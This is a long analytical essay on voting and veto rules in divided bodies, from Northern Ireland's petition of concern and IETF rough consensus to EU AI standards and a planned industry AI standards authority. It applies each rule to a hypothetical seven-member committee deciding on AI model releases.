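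Under the agreement, a petition seems to have been meant as more than a veto. *Implementing the ‘Petition of Concern’* (2018), by the Belfast human rights organisation CAJ, argues that a petition should also have sent the matter to a special committee, which would examine it and report. On that reading, the Assembly's own procedural rules turned a means of forcing an inquiry into a plain veto.

Members used the petition of concern heavily. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counted 115 petitions against 31 bills and motions between 2011 and 2016. Members had filed 33 in the previous term, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern*. There were fewer separate disputes than petitions, because 84% of the petitions concerned 14 bills, on which members blocked one amendment after another. Sixty of the petitions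 came in 2015, mostly over welfare reform.

The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had 38 of the 108 seats, so it could reach 30 signatures on its own. Its members signed 86 petitions, 82 of them without any other party. The two main nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the SDLP, each signed 29. Some of the subjects had little to do with protecting either community. The DUP used a petition to stop same-sex marriage in November 2015, although a majority had voted for it, 53 to 52. Petitions also blocked all sanctions against three of five members found guilty of misconduct.

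The Assembly still passed laws despite the veto. In a 2014 paper cited by The Detail, the legal scholar Alex Schwartz found that it had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. But this count leaves out any laws that members never proposed because they expected a petition.

The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* tightened the procedure. The 30 signatories can no longer all come from one party. Presenting a petition delays the vote by 14 days, after which 30 members must confirm the petition. Members cannot use a petition to block sanctions for misconduct or the vote on a bill's general principles. The required number of signatures stayed at 30 even though the chamber had shrunk to 90 seats, so the required share rose from 28% to a third. An Assembly committee had earlier agreed that the number should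 fall in proportion, which would have made it 25.

Petitions have become rarer, but unionist parties succeeded with at least three in 2026. In January a motion asking for observer status in the European Parliament won 50 votes to 33 but failed because no unionist supported it, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026). agendaNi calls this the first successful petition since 2015. The parties had agreed in 2020 that petitions would not apply to motions without legal force, such as this one, but the Assembly had not yet written the necessary rules.

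In June an amendment to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14 failed in the same way. Slugger O'Toole, a Northern Irish politics site, reported in its bulletin *What you need to know* (2026) that 32 nationalists supported the amendment and 34 unionists opposed it. Alliance members cast another 16 votes in favour, but these did not count towards the cross-community test. In November, Tuairisc.ie reported in *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* that a bill requiring a staffing plan for Irish-language schools had failed that month, although 43 of the 73 members present backed it.

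The November case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a minority is protecting itself or obstructing the majority. According to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026), the bill's sponsor called the petition an abuse of a mechanism for protecting minorities. The leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, which signed it, said the bill duplicated existing work and cost too much. Those are normal reasons to vote against a bill, but they don't obviously justify letting a minority overrule a majority. The DUP's leader linked the petition to Sinn Féin's conduct in an unrelated dispute over a parade.

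A weighted majority requirement of 65% would also have defeated all three proposals, which won about 60%, 59% and 59% of the vote. It would not have required putting members into communities, so Alliance members' votes would have had the same weight as everyone else's. An Assembly committee considered this threshold as a replacement for the petition, but the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Review of Petitions of Concern* records no consensus for it.

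### Two readings of the evidence

The political scientist Arend Lijphart defended mutual vetoes in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He accepted that a veto could let a minority tyrannise the majority, but he expected groups to use it sparingly. Each would know that the other could retaliate, and that constant vetoes would paralyse a government they both needed. A group that had a veto would also feel safer, and so have less reason to use it.

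The years from 2011 to 2016 count against that expectation, but they were not quite a fair test. The DUP could file a petition alone, while Sinn Féin and the SDLP needed each other, so the DUP could threaten retaliation more easily. Both sides now need partners and file fewer petitions, which fits Lijphart's account better, although the fall is partly because the Assembly did not function for long stretches after 2016. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Brexit and Beyond* records a more modest defence from the deputy first minister, Emma Little-Pengelly, who says a petition makes it clear where the communities do not agree.

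Donald Horowitz, Lijphart's best-known critic, argued in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) that leaders need a reason to moderate their positions. A guaranteed veto doesn't give them one, because they can keep their power by pleasing their own side. He preferred rules that reward politicians for winning support from other groups, such as ranked ballots where candidates need second preferences from voters outside their own community.

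Some evidence from Northern Ireland supports the worry that registration disadvantages people in the middle. At a December 2026 seminar described in Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026), Schwartz compared how often each party could cast a decisive vote under simple majority and under cross-community rules. He estimated that the cross-community rules reduced Alliance's voting power by about 41 percentage points, and that only the DUP gained. He assumed that all alliances between parties were equally likely, which is unrealistic in a divided assembly, but the June vote shows the same effect. Registration has not stopped voters from changing their allegiance, though, since Alliance grew into the third-largest party despite its disadvantage.

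The seven-member committee would have less protection against this hardening. Voters can support a centrist party however little influence its members' votes have, but a committee member whose vote never affects the outcome has a strong reason to join a camp. Some of the AI experts in Field's survey agreed with both sides on some points. If such people had to choose a side, the committee would lose the members best placed to broker an agreement.

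The committee can follow Horowitz's advice without a register. It could let a decision take effect immediately if it wins five votes, but only after a month if it wins four. Neither camp can reach five votes alone, so members who want a quick release have a reason to seek a vote from the other camp. This incentive is weaker for members who expect a catastrophe, because they gain nothing from an earlier release.

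Other divided societies have kept a veto but narrowed it. Schwartz noted that Belgium's version delays a measure instead of blocking it. In Bosnia, a community that claims a threat to its vital interests goes first to conciliation and then to the Constitutional Court, where it must prove that the measure would harm those interests. For Northern Ireland, Schwartz proposed presuming that petitions on subjects such as flags and language are legitimate unless someone shows that no community would suffer appreciable harm.

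For an AI oversight body, the natural equivalent is to presume that a veto is justified when a release cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. In other cases, the objectors would have to identify a specific harm. The weakness is that somebody must judge their claim, and the camps disagree about what counts as proof.

### Forcing scrutiny without deciding the outcome

In a 2005 article, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule used the term "submajority rules" for rules that let a minority of a set size take some action even if everyone else objects. At the US Supreme Court, for example, four of the nine justices can make the court hear a case, though it takes five to decide it. In either house of Congress, one fifth of the members present can demand a recorded vote.

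Vermeule observed that submajority rules usually govern procedure and argued that they make majorities accountable. A minority that demands a recorded vote cannot win it, but can make its opponents show where they stand. Submajority rules work badly for final decisions, because two minorities could order opposite things. If any three members of the committee could decide whether a model is released, the sceptics could release it on Monday and the concerned members could withdraw it on Tuesday. Inquiries do not conflict in this way, because two can run at the same time.

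In the Northern Ireland Assembly, 30 members' signatures are enough either to start a debate or to exercise a veto by setting a much higher bar for a vote. According to its minutes, the Assembly met on 31 March 2026 because at least 30 members had signed a notice, and it debated the cancellation of summer schemes in special schools. The debate takes up only an afternoon of the majority's time.

On the seven-member committee, any two members could order one outside test of a model before each vote. The concerned members might order a test of whether criminals can get round its safeguards, and the sceptics might ask for a proper estimate of the lives it would save. If the seventh member is undecided, a good test could settle the vote. The minority will sometimes use the power to harass, so the committee should cap the number of tests and the time they take.

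The share of members required to use a minority power also matters, because a minority can shrink below it. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can make it set up a committee of inquiry. After the 2013 election the two opposition parties had only 127 of the 631 seats, about a fifth, so the Bundestag temporarily lowered the requirement to 120 members. The opposition regained this power only because the governing parties agreed. If a camp of three on the committee lost one member, it could still use a power that requires two members, but not one that requires three.

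The European Union's AI Act includes a related power. It creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for stricter "systemic risk" rules. It must give the facts and its reasons.

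After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Act uses the word "may", so the Commission can also do nothing. It must inform a board of national representatives before using these powers in response to an alert, but the article on alerts does not require it to publish a reply. An alert is therefore weaker than the committee's outside test, which two members could insist on.

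Alerts also give a minority limited power, because they come from the panel as a whole. The Act leaves the detailed procedure to a separate Commission regulation. The Commission set out to recruit 60 experts. If 20 of them were alarmed about a model, they could send an alert under a rule requiring a quarter of the panel, but not under one requiring a majority. A low threshold is easier to justify for alerts than for vetoes, because a mistaken alert creates only some work for Commission staff and some paperwork for the developer. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so alerts have little track record.

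### Published dissents

The easiest power to give a minority is the right to publish its disagreement. When Meta's Oversight Board explains its rulings on posts and accounts, it can include the views of members who disagree. It usually attributes these views to "a minority" without naming anyone.

In May 2021, for instance, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but criticised the company for leaving it open-ended. A minority wanted users in his position to admit wrongdoing and promise to follow the rules before returning. Meta restored Trump's accounts in 2023 without that condition. The minority did not change the outcome, but later critics who thought Meta too lenient could cite its worked-out alternative.

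Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend published, reasoned decisions for AI companies too. They also want companies to respond publicly to advice that isn't binding. Both are members of the board, so they have an interest in its reputation. They report that the board has made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. These figures concern the whole board's decisions, so they are evidence for publishing reasons but only indirect evidence for publishing dissents.

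Dissents could be more useful on an AI committee than on a board that judges posts, because many of the committee's disagreements concern forecasts. If the concerned members write that attackers will defeat a model's safeguards within three months, everyone can check after three months whether they were right. This isn't possible if the dissent merely calls the release reckless. The sceptics should also make predictions when they lose, for example about how soon a competitor will release a similar model.

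A published dissent that details a model's weaknesses could help attackers, so part of it may have to stay confidential for a while. Companies may also fear that a dissent will be quoted against them in court, and press members for unanimity. Leaving out names offers little protection on a committee with fixed camps, since outsiders will guess who wrote what. Anonymity most helps the seventh member, who can disagree with either camp without publicly breaking with it.

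### Vetoes over the rules for AI chips

The choice between vetoes and supermajorities also arises between states. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a proposed secure processor on each AI chip that enforces rules on the chip's use. States could update the rules, so someone must decide who approves an update.

In the basic design, a small group of named approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each change. Any one of them can therefore veto a new rule, which makes it hard for any group to use the system against a rival. But the most risk-tolerant approver then sets the level of caution for everyone. Adding approvers protects more states, but it also slows decisions and makes it more likely that one approver will tolerate a lot of risk.

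The alternative is to require k of n votes. A state then has a veto only if it holds a blocking minority by itself, which is n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) If there are 100 votes and a change needs 67, a state needs 34 to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for that many, which would bring back the vetoes. They acknowledge that states might accept fewer if they were unsure who would be outvoted and wanted a check on any one country that became too powerful.

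Vetoes are more dangerous in this system because the rules expire. Each update lasts for a limited time, such as three months, so that everyone has to install the next one, and a chip without valid rules locks down. If every approver had to sign renewals, the one that needed its chips least could demand concessions from the rest. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that changing the rules should require all approvers to agree, but renewing the existing rules should require only a majority.

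Letting a single approver extend the rules would make a shutdown even less likely, but a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, although with three approvers, two could still refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome the threat of a shutdown, because AI development could then continue only with the consent of all the major powers. A government concerned about AI risk would have good reason to agree. If every party must approve a change, that government cannot tighten the rules over a sceptical government's objection, so its only real leverage would be refusing to renew them.

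Under a milder default, chips could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules when the current rules expired. The basic rules would allow ordinary uses but not advanced AI research. States on either side would then have less to fear from being outvoted, and might accept a supermajority rule instead of a veto. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from advanced research, and they expect the fallback to be too hard to build into early versions of the technology.

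## Consensus rules in standards bodies

Most standards bodies say they decide by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). ISO defines consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. Members must also have tried to take every view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't have to be unanimous.

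If three concerned members of the seven-member committee kept objecting to a release, they would surely count as an important part of the interests concerned, so there would be no consensus. A single sceptic who kept objecting might not count as one. ISO's rules leave that judgement to a committee's leaders, and give persistent objectors a right to be heard but not a veto.

ISO then counts votes as well. A draft standard passes its main ballot if at least two thirds of the committee's participating countries vote for it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Abstentions do not count. On a committee of seven, two votes against would exceed a quarter, so the rule would be as strict as requiring six votes.

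### From objection to appeal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, decides by rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that participants need not all agree, but the group must address each serious objection on its merits, however few people hold it.

Suppose the seven-member committee adopts this rule under an outside chair. Six members want to let customers retrain a model on their own data, and one objects that retraining might remove the model's safeguards. The chair should start by asking whether anyone cannot live with the proposal, and why. Resnick prefers this question to asking whether everyone agrees, because it separates options that people merely dislike from those they think will fail. If the objector prefers another plan but can accept this one, the committee already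 has full consensus.

If the objector thinks the safeguards will fail, the other six have to respond. They can change the proposal, for example by requiring tests of each retrained model. They can also show that the worry is mistaken, or accept that it is real but argue that the drawbacks of fixing it outweigh the benefits. If the objector is still unconvinced, the chair decides whether the committee has properly considered the objection and whether the proposal still meets its requirements. If so, the chair declares rough consensus and explains to the objector why the proposal will not change.

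A group does not have consensus if it has left an objection unanswered. In Resnick's example, a few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network, and nobody replies. Even if 100 others then write that the document is ready, there is no consensus. The same is true if the objectors give up because they are tired of arguing.

Under the IETF's rules, an objector who thinks the chair decided wrongly can ask the chair to reconsider, then appeal to the area director, who supervises several groups. Further appeals go to the steering group that approves standards and then to the Internet Architecture Board. An appeal must begin within two months of the decision becoming public. Objectors can appeal on technical as well as procedural grounds.

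### How much the chair decides

The chair has a great deal of discretion. What the Spec's *How the IETF works* notes that under the IETF's formal rules, 51% is too little for rough consensus, 99% is more than enough, and the chair decides the cases in between. Resnick argues that percentages cannot determine rough consensus at all. He describes a group in which half a dozen experts have answered one member's objection, and that member then recruits 100 people to repeat it. If the recruits have nothing to add when the chair questions them, the chair can still declare rough consensus for the experts' position.

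The chair has to give reasons and cannot dismiss an objection just because many people call it invalid. IETF chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an option, but Resnick treats the hum as a way to decide where to begin the discussion. His memo is only advice. Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing a draft of it, but encouraged Resnick to keep working on the ideas.

This discretion is easier to accept when the chair can check the answer to an objection, as when a test can show whether retraining removes a safeguard. But if the concerned members object that a release carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the sceptics reply that the figure is 0.01%, rough consensus leaves the chair to judge whether the reply is good enough. The chair's own estimate of the risk may well decide the question. Rough consensus therefore gives the chair the power that the seventh member would have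 under simple majority.

Resnick admits that the method can be extremely difficult when large factions hold opposite views. But he warns that resorting to a majority vote makes the next argument worse, because people take sides sooner and become less willing to change their minds.

Members of an IETF group writing rules for video calls in web browsers disagreed about which video format every browser should support. Some wanted H.264, which was already common but required patent royalties, and others wanted VP8, which Google offered free. Neither had rough consensus in November 2013, and the group discussed several ways to settle the dispute, including a vote. A year later it agreed that browsers should support both. The result looks a lot like what Resnick calls "horse-trading", in which each side drops its objection to the other's proposal and both go in. A committee deciding whether to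 publish a model's weights could not compromise this way, because it cannot both publish and withhold them.

### Why consensus takes so long

When neither side can outvote the other, the one that can bear delay longer may win. Economists call this a war of attrition. Suppose two companies back rival formats, winning is worth $12 million more than losing to each, and every month of argument costs each $1 million. In the simplest equilibrium, each company concedes at a steady rate of one chance in twelve a month, which makes the other indifferent between holding on and conceding. The dispute lasts six months on average and costs each company $6 million, which is what a half chance of winning is worth. A coin toss on the first day would have given each company the same chance of winning without that cost. If winning were worth $24 million more than losing, the average delay would double to a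 year.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a 2012 article by Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, models a contest in which each side privately knows how good its own proposal is, and the side with the better proposal holds out longer. Delay therefore helps to select the better technology, but an immediate random choice can be better or worse than the contest, depending on the case. In the model, reducing what each side stands to gain from winning shortens the delay and can give both sides more reason to improve their proposals beforehand.

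The benefit of consensus rules is doubtful when members are split into camps with opposed beliefs about AI. A member may hold out because they are right or because they are certain but wrong. Delay may also hurt one camp more than the other, and a camp that prefers the default outcome may never concede, as at the Federal Election Commission.

Simcoe tested the link between commercial stakes and delay in another 2012 article, *Standard Setting Committees*, using IETF records from 1993 to 2003. Standards took longer to write as the internet became a business. He measured commercial involvement by the share of participants in a group's discussions who came from companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He compared proposed standards with the IETF's informational documents, which require less agreement. Greater commercial involvement was associated with longer delays for the standards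 but not for the informational documents. This makes growing complexity a less likely explanation, since it should have slowed both. Companies may still have been drawn to the most contentious standards, so the comparison does not fully isolate their effect.

### Two wireless groups

Two working groups at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) failed in opposite ways in the same year. IEEE groups discuss objections at length, but a technical decision needs 75% of the votes. At the time, each participant in these two groups had one vote.

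The first group, 802.15.3a, was writing a standard for very fast wireless links over short distances. By 2003 it had reduced more than 20 proposals to two. One had backers including Intel and Texas Instruments, and Motorola backed the other. Each camp had more than a quarter of the votes, so each could block the other's proposal, and in January 2006 the participants voted to disband. Neither camp had much need for the group's approval. The Intel camp had already taken its design to another standards body, Ecma, which published it in December 2005. Neither design became common.

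The second group, 802.20, was working on mobile broadband. Participants earned a vote by attending meetings, so a company could gain votes by sending more employees and consultants. Competitors complained that Qualcomm and its allies dominated the group. In June 2006 the IEEE's standards board suspended all the group's work, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The competitors had their own interest in the matter, since Intel and Motorola were backing a rival technology and stood to gain from a delay. But the board took the complaints seriously enough to install new leaders, and in 2007 the group moved to one vote per organisation. It completed its standard in 2008.

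Giving one vote to each organisation instead of each participant can greatly reduce a large company's power. Suppose a group has 60 participants, 46 from one company and 14 from ten other organisations. If each participant has a vote, the company holds 77% of the votes and can pass anything. If each organisation has a vote, the company holds one of eleven. It could still pay smaller firms to join and vote with it, so the rule should also require members to disclose who funds them.

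Giving each organisation one vote would not have saved 802.15.3a, because both camps were coalitions of many companies. A 75% rule also does not protect a group from a takeover once one camp can recruit enough voters to pass the threshold.

### Packing a vote on plastic pipe

The best-known case of vote packing in a standards body concerned the US National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 a panel of the association approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the pipe that carries electrical wiring through buildings. The proposal still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting, where any member could vote.

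Steel companies, which made the existing conduit, signed up 230 new members to vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest producer, recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390. On appeal, the association's directors found that the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them.

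Without the steel companies' 230 recruits, the proposal would have won by 390 votes to 164, or 70%, assuming that all the recruits voted no and nobody else would have acted differently. The companies needed at least 226 recruits to block it under simple majority, but 32 would have been enough under a two-thirds rule. A high threshold therefore makes it harder to pass a proposal by packing a meeting, but easier to block one.

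Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued under competition law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the steel companies could not claim the immunity that protects lobbying of government. The association was a private body, even though governments routinely turned its code into law. The Court accepted that competitors may write standards together, but only because fair procedures can keep those with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

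Rough consensus would have dealt with the recruits differently. The steel companies argued that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. A chair following Resnick's advice would have asked whether the panel had answered that argument, and the 230 people who had come only to vote would not have strengthened it.

### Limits on who can vote

The fire association now lets people vote at its annual technical meeting only if they joined at least 180 days earlier. The waiting period makes packing the meeting slower and more visible, though a company that plans ahead can still do it. A small oversight body would need to adjust the rule. If a member of the seven-member committee resigned and the replacement could not vote for six months, the other six might split three to three in the meantime. The committee could instead bar new members only from votes on proposals announced before their appointment.

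Countries can also join shortly before a vote. In the weeks before ISO and the IEC voted on Microsoft's Office Open XML document format in September 2007, around ten countries upgraded to full voting status. The format fell short, with 53% of participating countries in favour, but it passed in 2008. The subcommittee for document formats, which had also gained members, then struggled to get half of them to return their ballots on other matters. A rule that removes the vote from members who stop using it would have helped.

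The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, also limits the composition of the group that votes. Its rules sort members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. No category should normally have more than a third of the members in a group that writes safety standards, or a majority in a group that writes other standards. ANSI also expects the group to try to resolve objections and to tell objectors about their right to appeal.

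When approval requires a two-thirds vote, the usual minimum, the one-third cap keeps any single interest from passing or blocking a standard alone, provided every member votes. In a group of twelve with four producers, four users and four general members, it takes eight votes to pass a standard and five to block one, so the producers can do neither alone. But if one of the other members misses the vote, the remaining seven are less than two thirds of eleven, and the producers have a veto.

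A cap based on employers avoids some of the trouble with registering members as concerned or sceptical, since a person's employer is easier to check than their beliefs about AI. But because the cap ignores those beliefs, it cannot balance the two camps. An oversight body could meet the cap and still fill the other two thirds of its seats with people who all think the danger is overstated, or who all expect a catastrophe.

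### Europe's committee for AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on standards bodies for the details. A company that follows an approved "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC gave most of this work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that the committee has more than 1,000 experts, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee.

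The standards were due in August 2025, but the two bodies said the work would run into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). In slides published by the Council of the EU, they blamed the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to build consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The European Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025). Either explanation could account for the delay without a deadlock between camps. But some of the questions are about values as much as engineering. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of how much bias in a system is acceptable, which technical expertise alone cannot settle.

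In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. Small groups of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the full working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also let a standard skip its last ballot, the Formal Vote, if the Enquiry, an earlier public consultation and vote, had gone well.

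Leaders of several of the standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the usual process. They said the drafting groups broke the two bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision to hand the drafting to selected experts unprecedented. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that every draft would still go to an Enquiry open to all national members. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, the two bodies were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure.

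Both sides have a point, because the measures keep the national vote but weaken the right to an answer. Normally, the experts work through the comments from the Enquiry before the Formal Vote. If a standard skips that vote, CEN-CENELEC says the experts will deal with the comments in the next version, after the first is in use. A minority could raise a serious fault and have to wait for a revision to get a response. By Resnick's test, that would be a majority vote with an unresolved objection. The drafting groups also gain the advantage of writing the text that everyone else has to react to. According to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter, the committee's chair responded to the complaints with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

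The first published standard does not show that the shortcuts were necessary. On 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, a working group agreed unanimously on a draft about quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it builds AI systems. The Enquiry ran until January, and the finished standard was out by July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Companies have been able to use it to show compliance since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Management procedures are probably easier to agree on than limits on risk or bias.

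The risk management standard, which matters more to the dispute between concerned and sceptical members, has taken longer. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of the Enquiry. The standard was still under development in September 2026, when Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in progress.

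By then legislators had adopted a July 2026 amendment that postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, and others to August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). This removed much of the urgency that had justified the shortcuts and reduced the downside of delay for any company that would rather not have the standards. The original Act gives the Commission a stronger way to end a war of attrition, since it can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Experts who expect this have more reason to settle.

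JTC 21 has some protection against a takeover. In 2022 the EU gave national standards bodies sole power over decisions on standards requested by the Commission, after the Commission complained that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI, the telecoms standards body, than the bodies representing all stakeholders. But companies can still influence the drafting. Kilian (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, lists unequal participation and influence in the committees among the main problems, and Hennessy and Mügge report that civil society groups have accused large technology companies of co-opting the process.

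Outsiders cannot easily check those allegations. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, says the public cannot see JTC 21's membership, the interests its members represent or the minutes of its meetings. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked in April 2026 whether the Commission had the legal power to require more openness, and in November called on it to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Without a public list of members and their interests, outsiders could not tell whether JTC 21 met a cap like ANSI's.

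Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, think traditional standards bodies should concentrate on well-established technical problems and leave the newest ones to faster institutions. JTC 21's record so far fits that advice, but a faster institution would not necessarily handle disagreement any better.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an AI standards body, based on a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

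Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Reports in September did not describe the body's enforcement powers. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but by early December they had not announced a board, a voting rule or an appeals procedure.

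The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Copying FINRA's board would not meet ANSI's cap, because FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry but still allows the industry nearly half the seats.

The new body could meet the cap if it were large enough. If the three founders took one seat each, developers would hold 43% of a seven-member board, and the board would need at least nine members to comply. But Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others also build advanced models. If eight developers each had a seat, the board would need 24 members. On a smaller board, they would have to share seats, perhaps by jointly electing three members. That would also partly answer a complaint from Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. He accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under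 the guise of safety and asked who would get to write the rules.

The other six seats on a nine-member board would be hard to fill with people independent of the developers. Cloud companies buy AI models, but some of them also invest in the developers. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and owns shares in it. Auditors would depend on the authority for certification and on the developers for work. Many academics who know the subject well have had funding from one of the companies. The authority would need to define ANSI's categories strictly, and it would have to publish each member's income and investments for anyone to trust those categories.

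A board that met the cap on votes could still be influenced through its funding. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because testing powerful models requires expensive staff and computing power. A company that could withdraw its share would have influence beyond its votes. Fixed contributions over several years would reduce that influence.

The lack of a legal mandate is a bigger problem. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. If membership in the AI authority is voluntary, a developer that loses a vote can leave. Each of the three founders would then have something close to a veto, even with one seat in nine, because a safety standard that one of the leading companies has publicly rejected would be worth much less to the other two.

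## What deliberation changes between opposed camps

Deliberation means exchanging reasons before a vote. In the closest test so far on AI risk, a concerned camp and a sceptical camp deliberated for eight weeks and ended almost as far apart as they began. Experiments with ordinary citizens have produced larger changes, sometimes towards agreement and sometimes away from it. Discussion can also help people agree on what they are arguing about, even if they never agree on an answer.

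### An eight-week argument about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though some critics said the two groups had barely engaged with each other's arguments.

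The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The organisers looked for collaborative people on both sides, so the two groups probably found it easier to start working together than members of a real committee would.

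Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each also had a video call with one member of the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

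| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned camp, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical camp, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical camp, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this slight narrowing had little to do with argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much the estimates would have changed without the deliberation.

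If views on the seven-member committee shifted in the same proportions, the concerned members' estimates would fall from 5% to 4% and the sceptics' would rise from 0.01% to 0.012%. Neither camp would cross the break-even point of 0.1%, so all six would vote as before.

The definition of catastrophe may have exaggerated the gap between the camps. It covered only extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy, so it excluded a future in which AI systems take control but most people survive. Yet the camps were also far apart on how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century, with medians of 32% and 1%.

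Misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement either. By the end, each camp could list the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. The sceptics had also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most had attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Although this preparation favoured the concerned camp, the sceptics hardly changed their views.

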